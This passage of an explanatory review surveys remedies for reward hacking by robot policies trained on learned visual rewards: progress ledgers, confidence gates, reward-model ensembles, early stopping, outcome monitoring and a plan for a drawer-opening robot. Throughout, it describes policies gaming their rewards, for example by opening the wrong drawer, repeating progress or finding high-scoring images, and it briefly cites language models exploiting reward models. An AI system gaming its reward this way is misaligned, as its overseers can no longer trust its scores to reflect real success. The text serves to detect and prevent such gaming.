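A policy can also exploit an accurate score by repeating the same progress. *TwinBridge* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a ledger, a record of what the robot has already earned in the current attempt. Each event, such as securing a grasp, earns credit only once, and only after the events that must come before it. Between events, the robot earns credit only when its progress passes its previous best, so pulling a test tube out of a holder and pushing it back to the same depth earns nothing.

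In the earlier example, a robot that swung between scores of 0.5 and 0.6 for 100 steps collected 5.5 under a rule that rewarded every increase. It would collect 0.6 under a rule that rewards only new record scores. Sun and colleagues give this reward through potential-based shaping and set the potential to zero when the attempt ends, so only the separate outcome reward encourages finishing.

The researchers used TwinBridge for five laboratory tasks, including loading a centrifuge and using a pipette. After at most 25 minutes of real practice per task, the robots succeeded in 49 of their last 50 attempts, ten per task. A version without a policy pretrained in simulation succeeded in 46 of 50, while a similar method with a sparse reward succeeded in 22 of 50. People corrected the robots during training, which also kept the policies away from some possible exploits.

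The method requires some labelled real images and a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory that supplies event and progress labels. Its weak point is the model that recognises events. The ledger never withdraws credit during an attempt, so if that model classifies a near miss as a grasp, the error can also allow credit for later events. There is also no direct penalty for letting go of the tube, so the robot loses only the time it takes to recover.

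### Refusing to pay for uncertain matches

Another safeguard is to withhold reward when the model has low confidence in its interpretation of the scene. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Reference-Anchored Reward Model, which needs one successful video of the task. It cuts the video into short overlapping clips and finds the one that best matches the robot's last few frames. That clip's position in the video gives the robot's progress, whether the robot is fast, slow or recovering from a mistake.

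The match must then pass a confidence gate. Each reference clip has its own threshold, calculated from how strongly the clips of the reference video match one another. The robot receives a reward of 1 if the match passes the threshold and lies further along the video than any earlier match, and 0 otherwise, so by default it gets no reward for an unfamiliar image.

Yang, Wang and colleagues compared the rewards for one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. The failed attempt earned half as much as the successful one with the gate, and 1.89 times as much without it. With Robometer under the same new-records rule, it earned 0.88 times as much. This comparison covers only one pair of attempts, but the researchers also trained policies on a real robot. The table shows the number of successes in 30 attempts, before training and after 90 practice attempts with each reward.

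| Task | Before | Sparse reward | Robometer | RARM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over an object | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

On the hand-over task, Robometer's detailed reward was worse than a plain success signal. RARM did better than both on every task, although the table doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the gate. In simulation, policies learned less well when there was no gate or when the gate was too strict.

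The gate may also withhold reward from a good solution that differs from the reference. When the researchers pushed the arm 20 cm off course during simulated attempts, success fell from 95.6% to 48.2%, though it fell to 24% or less with the competing rewards. Tasks with repeated movements are also difficult because one image can match several stages. Under the counting rule, the robot earns 1 for each new record, however large, so a fast attempt that skips half the reference clips earns about half as much as a slow one.

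RARM receives no instruction, so the reference video is its only definition of the task. If the task is to open the middle drawer, a robot pulling the upper one would move in much the same way, and it is unclear whether the match would fall below the threshold.

### Ensembles, KL penalties and early stopping

Another way to detect uncertainty is to train several reward models and see whether they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of combining such an ensemble are versions of one formula. For n scores r₁ to rₙ it gives

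−β log[(exp(−r₁/β) + … + exp(−rₙ/β)) / n],

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With a very large β this is the average score, and with a very small one it is the lowest score. In between, it is roughly the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If three models give an image 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.6, the lowest score is 0.1, and the formula with β = 0.5 gives 0.46. Three scores of 0.6 would stay at 0.6.

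Hahami and colleagues worked on language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise lowers rewards when an ensemble disagrees about them, but not for visual rewards. PROGRESSOR applies a related idea to video. It predicts a range for progress and subtracts a penalty when the range is wide, though this relies on one model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

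An ensemble of reward models doesn't help when they all make the same mistake. Averaging Robometer's and RoboReward's scores for the starting policy's drawer attempts would give wrong-object failures 0.78, compared with 0.56 for all attempts, so the reward would still fail the check that Luo and colleagues run before training. Models trained on similar videos may all give high scores to attempts on the wrong drawer.

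Stopping training early keeps a policy close to its starting behaviour, much as a KL penalty does. The best evidence on early stopping with visual rewards comes from Luo and colleagues, who tested their second starting policy at four points during training. They compared Robometer with a combined reward, which multiplies Robometer's score by the success classifier's. The table gives the KL divergence from the starting policy per decision, and the changes in outcomes in percentage points.

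| Training rounds | Robometer: KL | Success | Wrong object | Combined reward: KL | Success | Wrong object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 | 0.55 | +3.2 | −0.4 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 | 1.20 | +8.6 | −0.7 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 | 1.80 | +12.6 | −1.5 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 | 2.38 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Stopping Robometer's training after ten rounds would have avoided most of the new failures, but also most of the new successes. It would not have improved the ratio between them, since there were about 0.6 new wrong-object failures for each new success after ten rounds and 0.45 after forty. Under the combined reward, wrong-object failures did not rise even though the policy moved slightly further from its start. The direction of the change mattered more than its distance, which is all that a KL penalty restricts.

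Early stopping is more useful when true success rises and then falls, as it can when the highest-scoring behaviors are failures. But the learned score keeps rising after the peak, so choosing when to stop requires another measure of success. Staying close to a reference policy can also increase exploitation. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training made language models exploit the reward more during later online training. Nobody has shown the same effect for visual rewards, but the result is a reason not to assume a policy is safe because it stays close to the reference.

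### Watching the policy during training

Every remedy so far can fail without lowering the learned score, so someone has to measure outcomes separately from that score. In a simulator, the stored object positions are enough. On a physical robot, the measurement can come from a sensor on the drawer or a person watching the videos. It must not feed into the reward, or the policy may learn to exploit it too.

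A success rate is too coarse to detect exploitation. Counting named failures would have exposed the drawer problem, but Luo and colleagues' count of wrong-object failures left out attempts that opened both drawers. Counting every attempt that opened the upper drawer further, whatever the outcome, captures more of the change. From the first starting policy, the share of such attempts rose by 15.7 points under Robometer, while the share of wrong-object failures rose by 10.9. Under the true reward, the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer further rose by only 5.0 points.

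The number of attempts limits how small a change monitoring can detect. Suppose wrong-object failures rise from 14% to 25%. With 100 attempts before and 100 after, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points, so the rise is only twice the standard error. With 500 of each, the standard error is about 2.5 points. The increase of 0.7 points after ten rounds in the table above would be too small to detect with either sample size.

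Watching the highest-scoring attempts, where exploitation should be most common, is an easier way to find problems that reviewers don't already know to look for. In Luo and colleagues' experiments with the second starting policy, 16 attempts chosen at random would contain about three wrong-object failures on average, but the 16 that Robometer scored highest contained 13, and the top 64 contained 41.

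This kind of review can miss failures that score well but not at the very top. On the first starting policy's attempts, Robometer scored successes slightly higher than failures on average, so successes could fill the top of the list and push high-scoring failures out of view. Including some random attempts would help, as would separately reviewing the highest-scoring attempts that the independent measure counts as failures.

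### A plan for the drawer robot

The plan below combines these remedies for a robot that has to open the middle drawer. Some evidence supports each part, but no study has tested the combination.

| What the robot might do | Main remedy | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open the upper drawer | Hard negatives from the same cabinet; in simulation, the re-rendered reward | The model may fail on a new cabinet |
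| Pull its arm back without the drawer | Recorded slips with event labels | The camera may not show whether the gripper holds the handle |
| Hover by the handle | One-time credit for reaching it, and a separate reward for success | The robot may stop trying if success is too rare |
| Open and close the drawer repeatedly | A ledger that pays only for new progress | Closing the drawer costs little |
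| Find an unfamiliar image that scores high | A confidence gate, or push-back on unsuccessful attempts | Either may punish a good new solution |
| Open the drawer but damage something | Force limits in the robot's controller, and a count of damage | Small damage may leave no visible trace |

The first step is to collect a few hundred attempts by the untrained policy. A person labels each one as a success, a wrong-drawer failure, an empty pull or another failure, and separately notes whether the upper drawer moved. These attempts serve both to check the reward before training and to improve it. Marking the events in 100 imperfect attempts would take about 20 minutes at the rate Nie and colleagues report.

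If the reward fails the check, the builder records hard negatives. The operator opens each of the three drawers, with the camera and lighting unchanged. Each recording is a success for one instruction and a failure for the other two. Twenty recordings of each drawer therefore give 60 successes and 120 failures, which differ from the successes only in which drawer the instruction names. Some recordings should start with the upper drawer partly open, as it is in the real task. The builder then retrains the model and repeats the check on attempts not used in the retraining.

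The reward has two parts. The robot gets the largest reward for success, which a position sensor on the middle drawer registers at 54 mm. It also gets small rewards from the learned model, once each, for reaching the middle handle, gripping it and starting to move the drawer, in that order. The shaping formula subtracts these small rewards at the end of the attempt. A robot that pulls the upper drawer can therefore gain from the model's mistakes only within an attempt, and it never receives the reward for success.

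At regular intervals during training, the builder tests the policy on at least 100 new attempts, using a second sensor on the upper drawer, and watches the 16 attempts with the highest learned scores. The builder also decides in advance how much upper-drawer movement can rise before training stops, even if the success rate is still improving. If movement reaches that limit, the builder corrects the reward and restarts from the earlier policy, because a shorter or gentler run with the same reward would reduce successes as well as failures.
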